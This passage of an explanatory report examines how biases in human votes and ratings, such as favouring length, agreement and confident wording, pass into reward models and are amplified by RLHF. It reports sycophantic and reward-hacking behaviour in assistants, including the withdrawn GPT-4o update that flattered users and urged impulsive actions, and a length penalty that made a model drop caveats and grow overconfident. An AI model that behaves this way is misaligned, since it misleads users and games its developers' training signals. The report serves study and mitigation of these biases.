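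One explanation is that ordinary assistants in 2026 already agree with people about as much as people like, because developers have trained them on human ratings for years. The objective version, which people rated lowest, may also have done the most to make them reconsider. People who talked to it had about five times the odds of becoming less confident, though this estimate is very uncertain.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people answers at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived warmth peaked at the affirmative level, where the assistant supported the person but kept some balance. In most conditions it fell once the answers became sycophantic, though the decline was milder in some scenarios about personal relationships. Participants could tell the levels apart and noticed an especially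 large jump in sycophancy between the affirmative and sycophantic answers.

These results are compatible if people like an assistant more as it agrees with them more, but only up to a point, after which they like it less. Studies that compare a supportive assistant with a critical one will find that people prefer agreement, while studies that compare ordinary support with obvious flattery may find the opposite. Raters will therefore probably penalise crude flattery, but their ratings do little to discourage an assistant from siding with them tactfully.

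A cheerful tone also helps, though an assistant can be cheerful without agreeing. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, for which they used a language model to label the tone of answers in Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The effect was much smaller after the researchers accounted for the models, length and formatting, with a coefficient of 0.03 for a very positive tone compared with 0.24 for length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them. In Anthropic's older data, Oprea and Bâra found almost no correlation between people's choices and either positive sentiment (0.017) or polite wording (−0.007).

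### What people say they want

Few people would say they want an assistant to be long-winded or to flatter them. Before PRISM's participants rated any answers, they scored how important various qualities were to them from 0 to 100, so what they said they wanted can be compared with what they rated highly. They gave helpfulness an average of 89.6 and factual accuracy 88.7. Reflecting their own values came last, at 54.2. They weren't asked about length, which had the strongest link with their ratings of the answers.

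In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a test of whether people who say they care more about a quality also reward it more. They first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting figures and names to gauge factual content. On this measure, stated priorities barely predicted what people rewarded. People who placed a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities rewarded it by only 0.09 points more on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

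The result changed when they used other people's impressions instead of features of the text. Participants who cared more about factual accuracy gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found factual, and the same was broadly true of the other qualities. The average difference was 0.93 points and statistically clear. People's stated priorities therefore seem sincere, and the text measures poorly matched what people mean by words like "factual".

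This is only partly reassuring, because other people's impressions are not a check of the facts and were themselves linked to length. Someone who wants factual answers may rate a long answer highly because they see signs of factual content in it. The resulting preference pair records that the long answer won, but not why.

Asking raters for their reasons would reveal little about whether length influences their ratings, so a developer who wants to know has to measure the length of the answers. Participants' reasons for a choice closely followed how well they thought the answer did on the quality in question, with a standardised coefficient of 0.55. In the same analysis, the coefficient for the answer's actual length was about 0.03.

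People are more informative when they comment on length directly. In their written comments, at least 24% of participants asked at some point for longer or more detailed answers, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Participants apparently knew what they liked, but they couldn't mention it in a survey about abstract qualities.

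Participants also differed considerably in how much they valued length. Chen and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the effect follows a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings will favour answers that are longer than those people want.

### How the effects compare with those in online votes

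Longer reviews and longer assistant answers have surprisingly similar advantages. The average correlation for online reviews implies that the longer of two reviews is the more helpful about 53% of the time, or 57% for hotels, restaurants and similar services. If differences in length follow a bell curve, Arena's 2024 coefficient implies that the longer of two answers from equally strong models wins about 55% of the time. The lawyers' choices suggest a stronger effect, in which the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 63% of the time.

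The comparison between reviews and assistant ratings is rough. Reviews of different products vary in many ways besides length, which weakens the correlation between length and helpfulness votes, while a rater who sees two answers to the same question side by side can easily notice which is longer. Style control also adjusts for some models being both better and wordier, and most of the review studies make no such adjustment for the writer.

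Studies of reviews and studies of assistants share no common measure of confidence, and even the direction of its effect may differ. Yelp users were more likely to find a review useful if it expressed some doubt. Caveats in assistants' answers had no clear effect on ratings, and assertive wording made people overestimate accuracy. People may value doubt in a review because they suspect the reviewer's motives, and they may not suspect an assistant's.

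Agreement appears to have a large effect in both settings. In Apple's App Store, each star between a review's rating and the app's average cut the odds of a helpful vote by 38%, so a review that matched the average had about 2.6 times the odds of one two stars away. Among the 500 people who tried three assistants, about 2.4 times as many chose the sycophantic one as chose each of the others on average. The similarity between these ratios may be a coincidence, because distance from the average is only an indirect measure of disagreement with the reader, and choosing an assistant to talk to is different from rating an answer. The effect in assistants is also large only against a challenging alternative, and may vanish against an ordinary assistant that is already fairly agreeable.

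## What happens when a model is trained to win such ratings?

Training an assistant to win ratings can turn a slight bias in people's judgment into a large change in what the assistant writes. Helpfulness votes only sort texts that already exist. If readers slightly favour long reviews, the longest review on a page may move up a place or two, but its length stays the same. Training leads the assistant to write new answers that score higher, so its answers can keep getting longer for as long as extra length raises the score. Reviewers can also write to win votes, but longer reviews take them more time to write.

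### A small bias and a cheap feature

Suppose a reward model scores answers by their quality plus 0.1 times their length, so a unit of length counts for a tenth as much as a unit of quality. Changing the assistant also has a cost, because developers penalise it for drifting from the original model. Let q and l be the changes in quality and length, and let the cost grow with the square of each. If length is 50 times easier to change than quality, training maximises

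q + 0.1l − c(q² + l²/50)/2

where c is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is q = 1/c and l = 5/c. Length therefore changes five times as much as quality, even though the reward model gives quality ten times the weight. Halving the penalty doubles both changes and leaves the ratio between them the same.

In the standard method, a feature is easier to change if it already varies a lot among the original model's answers. For a feature that follows a bell curve, the penalty for a change is proportional to the square of the change divided by the feature's variance. If length had 50 times the variance of quality, the same change in length would incur a fiftieth of the penalty. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, but a language model can vary the length of an answer from 100 words to 600 more easily than it can become more accurate.

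Quality still improves in this example, so users may be better off overall. If each extra unit of length makes an answer 0.1 units less useful, they keep half the gain in quality. If it makes the answer 0.2 units less useful, they gain nothing. If the loss per unit is larger than 0.2, training makes the assistant less useful while its reward keeps rising.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

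The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known result that ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. If 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 23% if β is 1. If β is 10, the share rises to 65%, so a slight preference among raters makes agreement the assistant's usual response.

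The effect is much smaller if the original model hardly ever agrees with the falsehood. If it did so in 0.1% of its answers, the same training would raise that share only to about 0.7%. The example also gives every agreeing answer the same reward, but real rewards vary. With a large β, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many good corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

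In the next test, a model wrote several answers to each question and only the one with the highest reward was kept, as a simple substitute for training. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where rewards favoured it and fell on the others. This had to happen if the reward gap was real, so the test mainly confirms that the gap also exists in answers the model writes without being told which side to take.

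Optimisation should therefore make an assistant less sycophantic on most of the questions, but the overall effect depends on the mix of questions and the size of each gap. In this study, a model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own requests, because a rater who holds a false belief is more likely to reward an answer that repeats it. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and votes on Arena should encourage more sycophancy than paid ratings of answers to other people's requests.

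### Length, lists and copying

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *ODIN* (2024) describes verbosity as the most common form in practice and attributes it largely to raters' preference for longer answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much training amplifies such a preference. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, using rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. The summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but the model's summaries doubled in length during training. People also slightly preferred summaries that copied more from the post, and the model's copying doubled too.

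Training can also exaggerate a feature for which raters showed no preference. In one experiment, training an assistant on helpfulness ratings raised the share of its answers written as lists to about 50%. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, but the reward models had apparently learned to favour them anyway. Averaging five reward models did not prevent this, because they tended to make the same mistake.

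Other rewards can have the opposite effect on length. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being consistent with the original article, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. Although the models were tiny by today's standards, these experiments remain useful because they compare the human data directly with the trained model's output.

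### How far reward models depart from people

Some of the distortion arises before the assistant's training begins, when the reward model learns from the ratings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models and people respond to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest changed as little as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which version was better.

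Across all the features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They conflicted more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, the highest rate. The lowest rate was about 15%, on structure, where both the models and people strongly favoured lists.

The results for flattery are harder to interpret. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, so the models were no more biased towards flattery than people were. But the models disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs. Choosing at random would have produced 50% disagreement, so the models were only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the flattering answer.

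These figures probably overstate the reward models' errors somewhat. The majority vote of three people is noisy, so even a perfect model of average opinion would sometimes disagree with it. People could also call a tie, but a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. The researchers' formula counts a tie as not preferring the exaggerated version.

AI judges favored flattery more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. Those models are now old, but the result is a warning to developers who replace human raters with AI judges to avoid human bias.

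Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human preference pairs used to train the reward models, to find out whether the models had learned their preferences from skewed data. When only one of the two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models magnify such imbalances.

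However, the size of the imbalance does not explain the size of the error. The imbalance was larger for structure than for jargon, but the reward models agreed with people about structure and had a large error on jargon. This is possibly because, in ordinary data, the answer with more technical terms is often also the more knowledgeable one, so a reward model learns to associate jargon with quality. The rewritten pairs break that association. Training can break it too, because an assistant can add technical terms without giving a more knowledgeable answer.

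### Which biases persist in 2026?

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. It found that all five favoured answers that agree with the user and answers that sound certain. It also found biases towards longer and towards shorter answers.

To test for agreement, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each reward model gave the suggested answer the highest reward.

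| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The newer models come closer than the old one, but even the best switched to the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer.

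To test the effect of confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer hedged this way. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. People showed no clear bias of this kind in the PRISM ratings, although that study counted every sort of caveat.

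The tests also found less obvious biases. In multiple-choice questions, rewards depended partly on whether the correct option came first or last. Rewards also correlated weakly, typically at about 0.1, with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's style. All these faults are in reward models, and the researchers did not measure how much of each an assistant would pick up in training.

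### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, and quickly withdrew the update, which had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

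In its fuller account, published on May 2, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

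This could happen even if neither signal changed. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points from an agreeable answer and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, the agreeable answer loses 0.22 points overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the answer gains 0.02 points, and training encourages agreement instead of discouraging it.

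OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that data. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released it.

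That trial was a poor check on this problem. OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. Users' approval was therefore used both to train the model and to evaluate it. If people approve of agreeable answers, both steps will favour sycophancy.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes training against sycophancy directly, by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

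So the process that amplifies sycophancy can also reduce it if the reward penalises sycophantic answers. But these results may be too favourable if OpenAI used similar scoring in training and testing. Training would then remove the kinds of sycophancy that the scorer detects, and the test would miss the rest.

Small, unnoticed rewards can have large effects. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

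The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, although the reward had never applied to them. One likely reason is that developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a habit that one reward encouraged can enter the training data for everything else. GPT-5.5 also had the habit because its training started before OpenAI found the cause.

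This case is evidence that amplification still happens in large commercial models, but not that human ratings are biased, because OpenAI does not say that users' votes produced this reward. Goblins were easy to notice, but a slight increase in agreement or unjustified confidence would be much harder to spot, since no single word would reveal it.

### Gains in usefulness

Developers still train on human feedback because it makes assistants more useful. In Alibaba's WorldPM experiments, for example, even Stack Exchange votes helped produce a better assistant.

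Eisenstein and colleagues also found large gains. They generated several summaries of each post and used a typical reward model to choose the best. The chosen summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time. However, a larger reward model trained on the same human data made this comparison, so it may have shared some of the smaller model's biases, including any preference for length.

A reward model's biases do not always reach the assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that favoured direct answers over hedged ones. After 600 training steps, in each of four runs, the assistant's average stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions were about the same as before. Confidence rose and accuracy fell only when the researchers added a penalty for length. The assistant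 was already quite confident before training, averaging about 80%, and longer training might have had more effect.

The balance between usefulness and distortion also depends on how far training goes. Eisenstein and colleagues had a separate language model, which had not learned from the same ratings, judge the trained model's answers. Once the trained model had drifted too far from the original, its win rate fell even though its reward was still rising. Early in training, a model can probably raise its reward by fixing real faults in its answers. Once those faults become hard to find, longer answers, lists and agreement may be the easiest ways left to raise it.

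## Can the distortions be removed from votes and ratings?

Websites and developers can remove much of the effect of position and earlier votes, because they can change both without changing the text. Length, tone and agreement with the reader are part of the text, and they sometimes make it more useful. Correcting for them often removes something people had good reason to want, or makes a related bias worse.

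### Changing how people vote

Random order is the simplest remedy for position bias. It has almost no drawback in paid comparisons, where the rater reads both answers anyway, but on a website it shows readers many poor texts. With a total of 1,518 people, Lerman and Hogg compared five ways of ordering their 100 science stories: random, most recommendations first, most recently recommended first, a fixed order, and the reverse of that fixed order.

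A story's appeal was defined by the votes it received in random order, so random order was bound to look unbiased. Of the other four orders, putting the most recently recommended story first produced votes that best matched appeal. Two separate runs of this order also agreed much better about the most appealing stories than two runs ranked by total recommendations. Each new recommendation can send a different story to the top, so no story holds the best place for long. But readers see fewer good stories. For most participants, stories from the most appealing fifth took up less than 40% of the first 20 places, a smaller share than when stories were ranked by total recommendations.

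Lerman and Hogg suggest that a site could estimate appeal from its first visitors and then put the best texts in the most visible places. Showing those visitors the texts in random order would remove position bias from the estimates, but chance would still affect them. Suppose 200 people read each of two new answers. If 10% of readers would upvote one and 5% the other, the better answer gets more upvotes about 97% of the time. If the figures are 6% and 5%, it gets more only about two-thirds of the time.

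Hiding scores removes a cue for herding, but scores can still influence votes if they determine the order in which items appear. With the science stories, hiding the counts spread votes more evenly but did not clearly make them more accurate. Lerman and Hogg also describe experiments by Salganik and colleagues in which people rated songs by unknown bands. Sorting the songs by popularity made the outcome more unequal and harder to predict, and displaying their popularity increased both effects.

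A written standard of quality can make judgments more consistent, as the four grades did in the study of camera reviews. However, that study used paid graders, not shoppers casting ordinary votes, and a standard helps only if it describes what readers need.

### Correcting votes that people have already cast

Some corrections for old votes are simple rules, such as the Stanford dataset's requirement that the comment with the higher score was posted later. Other corrections use statistical models to estimate how much rank and earlier votes influenced each new vote.

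Lee and colleagues called their 2016 model the Chinese Voting Process, after the Chinese Restaurant Process, a standard model in which popular options attract more people. In the first stage, a reader chooses a text to vote on or writes a new one. The chance of choosing a text is proportional to 1/(1 + rank)^τ, where τ measures how strongly readers favour the top of the page. If τ is 1, readers are 1.5 times as likely to choose the first text as the second. In the second stage, the reader votes up or down, depending on the text's quality, its relative length and its earlier votes.

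The order of the votes matters in this model. Suppose one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while another gets upvotes and downvotes in turn. Both finish with a score of zero. But the first downvote on the first answer went against a clear majority, so the model gives it more weight. In the researchers' example, it lowers the estimated quality from 0.574 to 0.237. After all six votes, the first answer's quality is −0.175 and the second's is −0.166. (Both are negative partly because the model ignores each answer's first vote, which was an upvote.)

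Lee and colleagues tested the model by comparing its rankings with the tone of readers' comments on Amazon and Stack Exchange. Its quality estimates matched the comments more closely than the sites' own rankings did. However, the model uses rank only to predict which text a reader will choose, so its quality estimates do not directly correct for position.

*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, published in 2025, adds rank to the voting stage. The chance that a vote is positive becomes

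1/(1 + exp(−(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))))

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length and D is its displayed rank, with 1 at the top. The other symbols measure how strongly voters respond to each influence.

For example, suppose an answer has average length (L = 0) and a quality of 0.5, with λ = 1 and β = 2. If it is at the top of the page and 80% of its votes so far are positive, its next vote has a 91% chance of being positive. If it is at rank four and its earlier votes are evenly split, the chance is 80%. To compare answers fairly, the method averages each answer's chance over the mix of ranks and earlier votes found in the whole community.

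In the paper's simplest example, two answers each get three upvotes, one always at rank one and the other always at rank two. The model estimates the first answer's quality at 0.466 and the second's at 0.486, because it treats upvotes as harder to get lower down the page.

This small gap arises because the fitting method discourages large values, so it attributes the upvotes partly to quality and partly to position, with more attributed to position at the top. The votes themselves are no evidence for the gap, since they are all positive at both ranks. In the mirror-image example, where each answer has three downvotes, the answer at rank two gets the lower quality estimate (−0.486, compared with −0.467). This is strange because, if a high position makes readers more favourable, downvotes there should count more against an answer. The problem should matter less in real communities, where there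 are thousands of votes from which to estimate the actual effect of position.

### Tests on 120 Stack Exchange communities

The researchers applied the 2025 model to the 120 largest communities on Stack Exchange and compared its rankings with two substitutes for true quality: the tone of the comments on each answer and a helpfulness score from GPT-4o. By either standard, the 2025 model beat both the raw score and the 2016 model in 74% to 78% of communities, depending on the measure of fit.

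The rankings were still only loosely related to GPT-4o's scores. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. (This τ is unrelated to the one in the 2016 model.) In the eight communities with detailed results, the 2025 model's τ was between 0.15 and 0.26. The table converts τ for four of them into the approximate share of pairs in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

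| Community | Raw score | 2016 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 54% | 61% | 63% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| MathOverflow | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| Code Golf's discussion forum | 59% | 58% | 58% |

The paper's significance tests compare the new model only with the raw score, not with the 2016 model. But the new model beat the 2016 model in 87% to 94% of communities, though often by small margins, and so many wins would be hard to explain by luck.

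A lack of votes is one reason for the weak results. The researchers also generated artificial votes from their own formula, so they knew each answer's true quality and the model was correct by design. Even then, the model put only about 68% to 78% of answer pairs in the right order. The figure was lowest for the philosophy community, where answers averaged 6.5 votes each.

With real votes, the model also depends on the strong assumption that, once we know an answer's relative length, nothing else affects both its earlier votes or rank and how people vote on it now. An author's gold badge probably violates this assumption, because it can attract votes throughout an answer's life. The model's estimate of quality would then include the effect of the badge, as well as the effects of a confident tone or an opinion that most voters share. In its main definition, the estimate also keeps each answer's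 own length, so any preference for long answers remains.

The data also include only people who voted, so the model has no record of readers who looked at an answer and moved on.

Both standards of quality also depend partly on the crowd. People who comment on an answer can see its score, and the researchers gave GPT-4o the comments and told it to consider them. AI judges also tend to favour long answers, so GPT-4o and the model could agree partly because both favour length. A more independent test would have new readers judge the answers in random order, without seeing scores or comments.

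### Removing length from the reward

Developers can correct a reward model by changing its training data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried length balancing in *A Long Way to Go*, adjusting the data so that the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On a dataset of 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting the labels fell from 70% to 61.9%. On WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared answers to open-ended questions, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

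These were small models from 2023, but a drop in accuracy is still hard to interpret. Suppose raters choose the more useful answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and a longer but less useful one in the other 20. A perfect judge of usefulness would agree with the raters only 80% of the time. A reward model that had learned their preference for longer answers could agree with them more often. Lower accuracy may therefore mean that a correction has removed useful information, or that it has removed the length bias as intended.

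Another of the study's experiments suggests that length and usefulness are closely linked. The researchers trained an assistant with a reward that depended only on how close its answers came to a target length. On WebGPT questions, simulated raters preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for an assistant trained with the normal reward model. When the longest of eight answers from the original model was used instead, it was preferred only 48% of the time, so training for length apparently changed the answers in other ways too, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

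Balanced data may not be enough to prevent length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a standard reward model whose training data had no explicit preference for length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate artificial pairs of answers that separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

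Another approach scores length separately. ODIN trains one part of the reward model to track length and another to ignore it, then discards the first part when training the assistant. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) keeps both parts and adds a third that sets how much length should count based on the request. A simple question may need only a sentence, while a request for an explanation may need several paragraphs. The table shows the paper's results on WebGPT.

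| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Length balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress length even where users want it. But they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by what the question required, so a pair in which padding misled the rater counts as one where length was wanted. The adaptive method had no clear advantage over the uncorrected model on other data. On Stack Exchange votes, it was 59.1% accurate, compared with 60.7% for the uncorrected model.

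Some methods adjust the scores of a finished reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracts it. This raised scores on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a second, small model to fit a curve relating length to reward. A curve is plausible because going from 50 words to 100 may matter more than going from 1,000 to 1,050.

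Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration method again on five reward models. Across all requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four newest models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than it had been in either direction before calibration. This can happen if difficult requests tend to receive both longer answers and higher rewards. Subtracting the overall trend then penalises long answers to every request, including requests where length had no effect. The correlation within each request is the one that matters for training, because the assistant has to choose between answers to the same request.

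### Editing a trained reward model

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, and developers can try to remove the part of it that tracks a bias. To do this for length, *One Bias After Another* used concise and wordy versions of correct answers to maths questions. The average difference between their internal representations gives a direction, p, associated with wordiness. The researchers then replaced each answer's representation, h, with

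h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength of the edit. When α is 1, the edit removes everything that lies along that direction.

This method reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and position. In the oldest of the five reward models, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The length edit lowered average accuracy on a general test from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also used reward models to pick the best of 64 attempts at maths questions, whose answers are easy to check. The share of correct picks was 62.1% before the edit and 62.8% after it.

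Removing a preference for confidence was riskier. In one reward model, the edit raised the correlation between the level of confidence the model favoured and whether the answer was correct, from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Confidence had apparently carried useful information in the second model, and an edit of half the strength preserved that information.

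The edit could not reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' wrong answers, without also reducing agreement with their right answers or causing some other loss. This is understandable, since good and bad agreement differed in these tests only in whether the user was right. The models' sensitivity to particular writing styles was also hard to remove.

Newer methods aim to fit the correction to each set of answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases during scoring, including one toward answers that repeat the user's words. BiasReducer (Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy by how much they influence rewards in a new dataset. It then reduces the reward model's dependence on the most influential ones, without using data on which answers people preferred.

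On Arena votes in which style conflicted with the voter's choice, BiasReducer raised average agreement with voters from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is a large improvement, but only about what random guessing would achieve. This test also favours any method that weakens the influence of style.

The training results are more informative. A small Qwen model's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated answers higher for quality after training with the edited reward model (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 for the original) and found them less sycophantic. For a Llama model, quality was almost the same with either reward model, but the edit made answers shorter and less sycophantic.

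A feature may influence rewards for good reason. On difficult legal questions, for example, longer answers may deserve higher rewards because they cover more of the law, yet BiasReducer might still select length for removal. BiasReducer limits the damage by restricting how much accuracy each edit may lose on a separate set of human preferences, but those preferences may contain the same biases.

### When one bias replaces another

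Correcting one bias can strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their experiment with a small Llama model, the length penalty changed the reward to

original reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100

where λ was 0, 4 or 8. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the assistant's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct.

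A caveat such as "I'm not completely certain, so you may want to check this" is about 15 tokens long. The penalty for those tokens is 0.6 points when λ is 4 and 1.2 points when λ is 8, so the assistant can raise its reward by leaving out the caveat. A reward model that already favours direct answers will not discourage this.

The experiment does not prove that overconfidence caused the extra errors, because the penalty may also have removed reasoning that had helped the assistant reach the right answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, which suggests the assistant kept its general knowledge.

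There is less evidence that penalising length makes models more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement. But this is only a correlation, and in the training experiment the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

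Standard tests can miss such shifts because they score a fixed set of answers, while training leads the assistant to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the results on a fixed set can be identical whether a correction succeeds, shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the testers know how good every answer in the set is. The outcome also depends on how the assistant answers at the start of training. If its answers already vary a lot in confidence, for example, greater confidence may be an easy way to raise the reward.

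To detect whether a correction has shifted the bias to another feature, developers can use the corrected reward model to train an assistant, or to choose among its answers, and then measure several features of the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and checking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without shifting the bias. Even the recommended test would miss a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

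### Measuring usefulness without votes

Suppose that an extra 100 words raises an answer's odds of winning a comparison by 20%. The extra words may be worth that much to readers, or they may be worth nothing and raters may just favor longer answers. Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot show which is right. Developers should leave the reward alone if the extra words are worth that much, but remove the whole effect of length if they are worth nothing.

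Position poses less of this problem, because showing answers in random order can remove its effect without anyone having to decide what makes an answer useful.

To correct for length, confidence or agreement, researchers need evidence of usefulness that does not come from votes. In mathematics and programming, they can check the answer or run the code. For factual questions, they can compare the answer with a reliable source, although a correct answer may still be hard to understand. Such evidence is harder to find for advice, explanations and reviews. Expert raters may also favour length, as the lawyers' choices suggest, and AI judges have their own biases.

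Later outcomes, such as whether a buyer returns a camera or a repair works, would be better evidence of helpfulness than votes or ratings. But these outcomes can take weeks to appear, and they depend on much besides the text the person read. If researchers have to ask people to report them, those who reply may be no more typical than those who vote.
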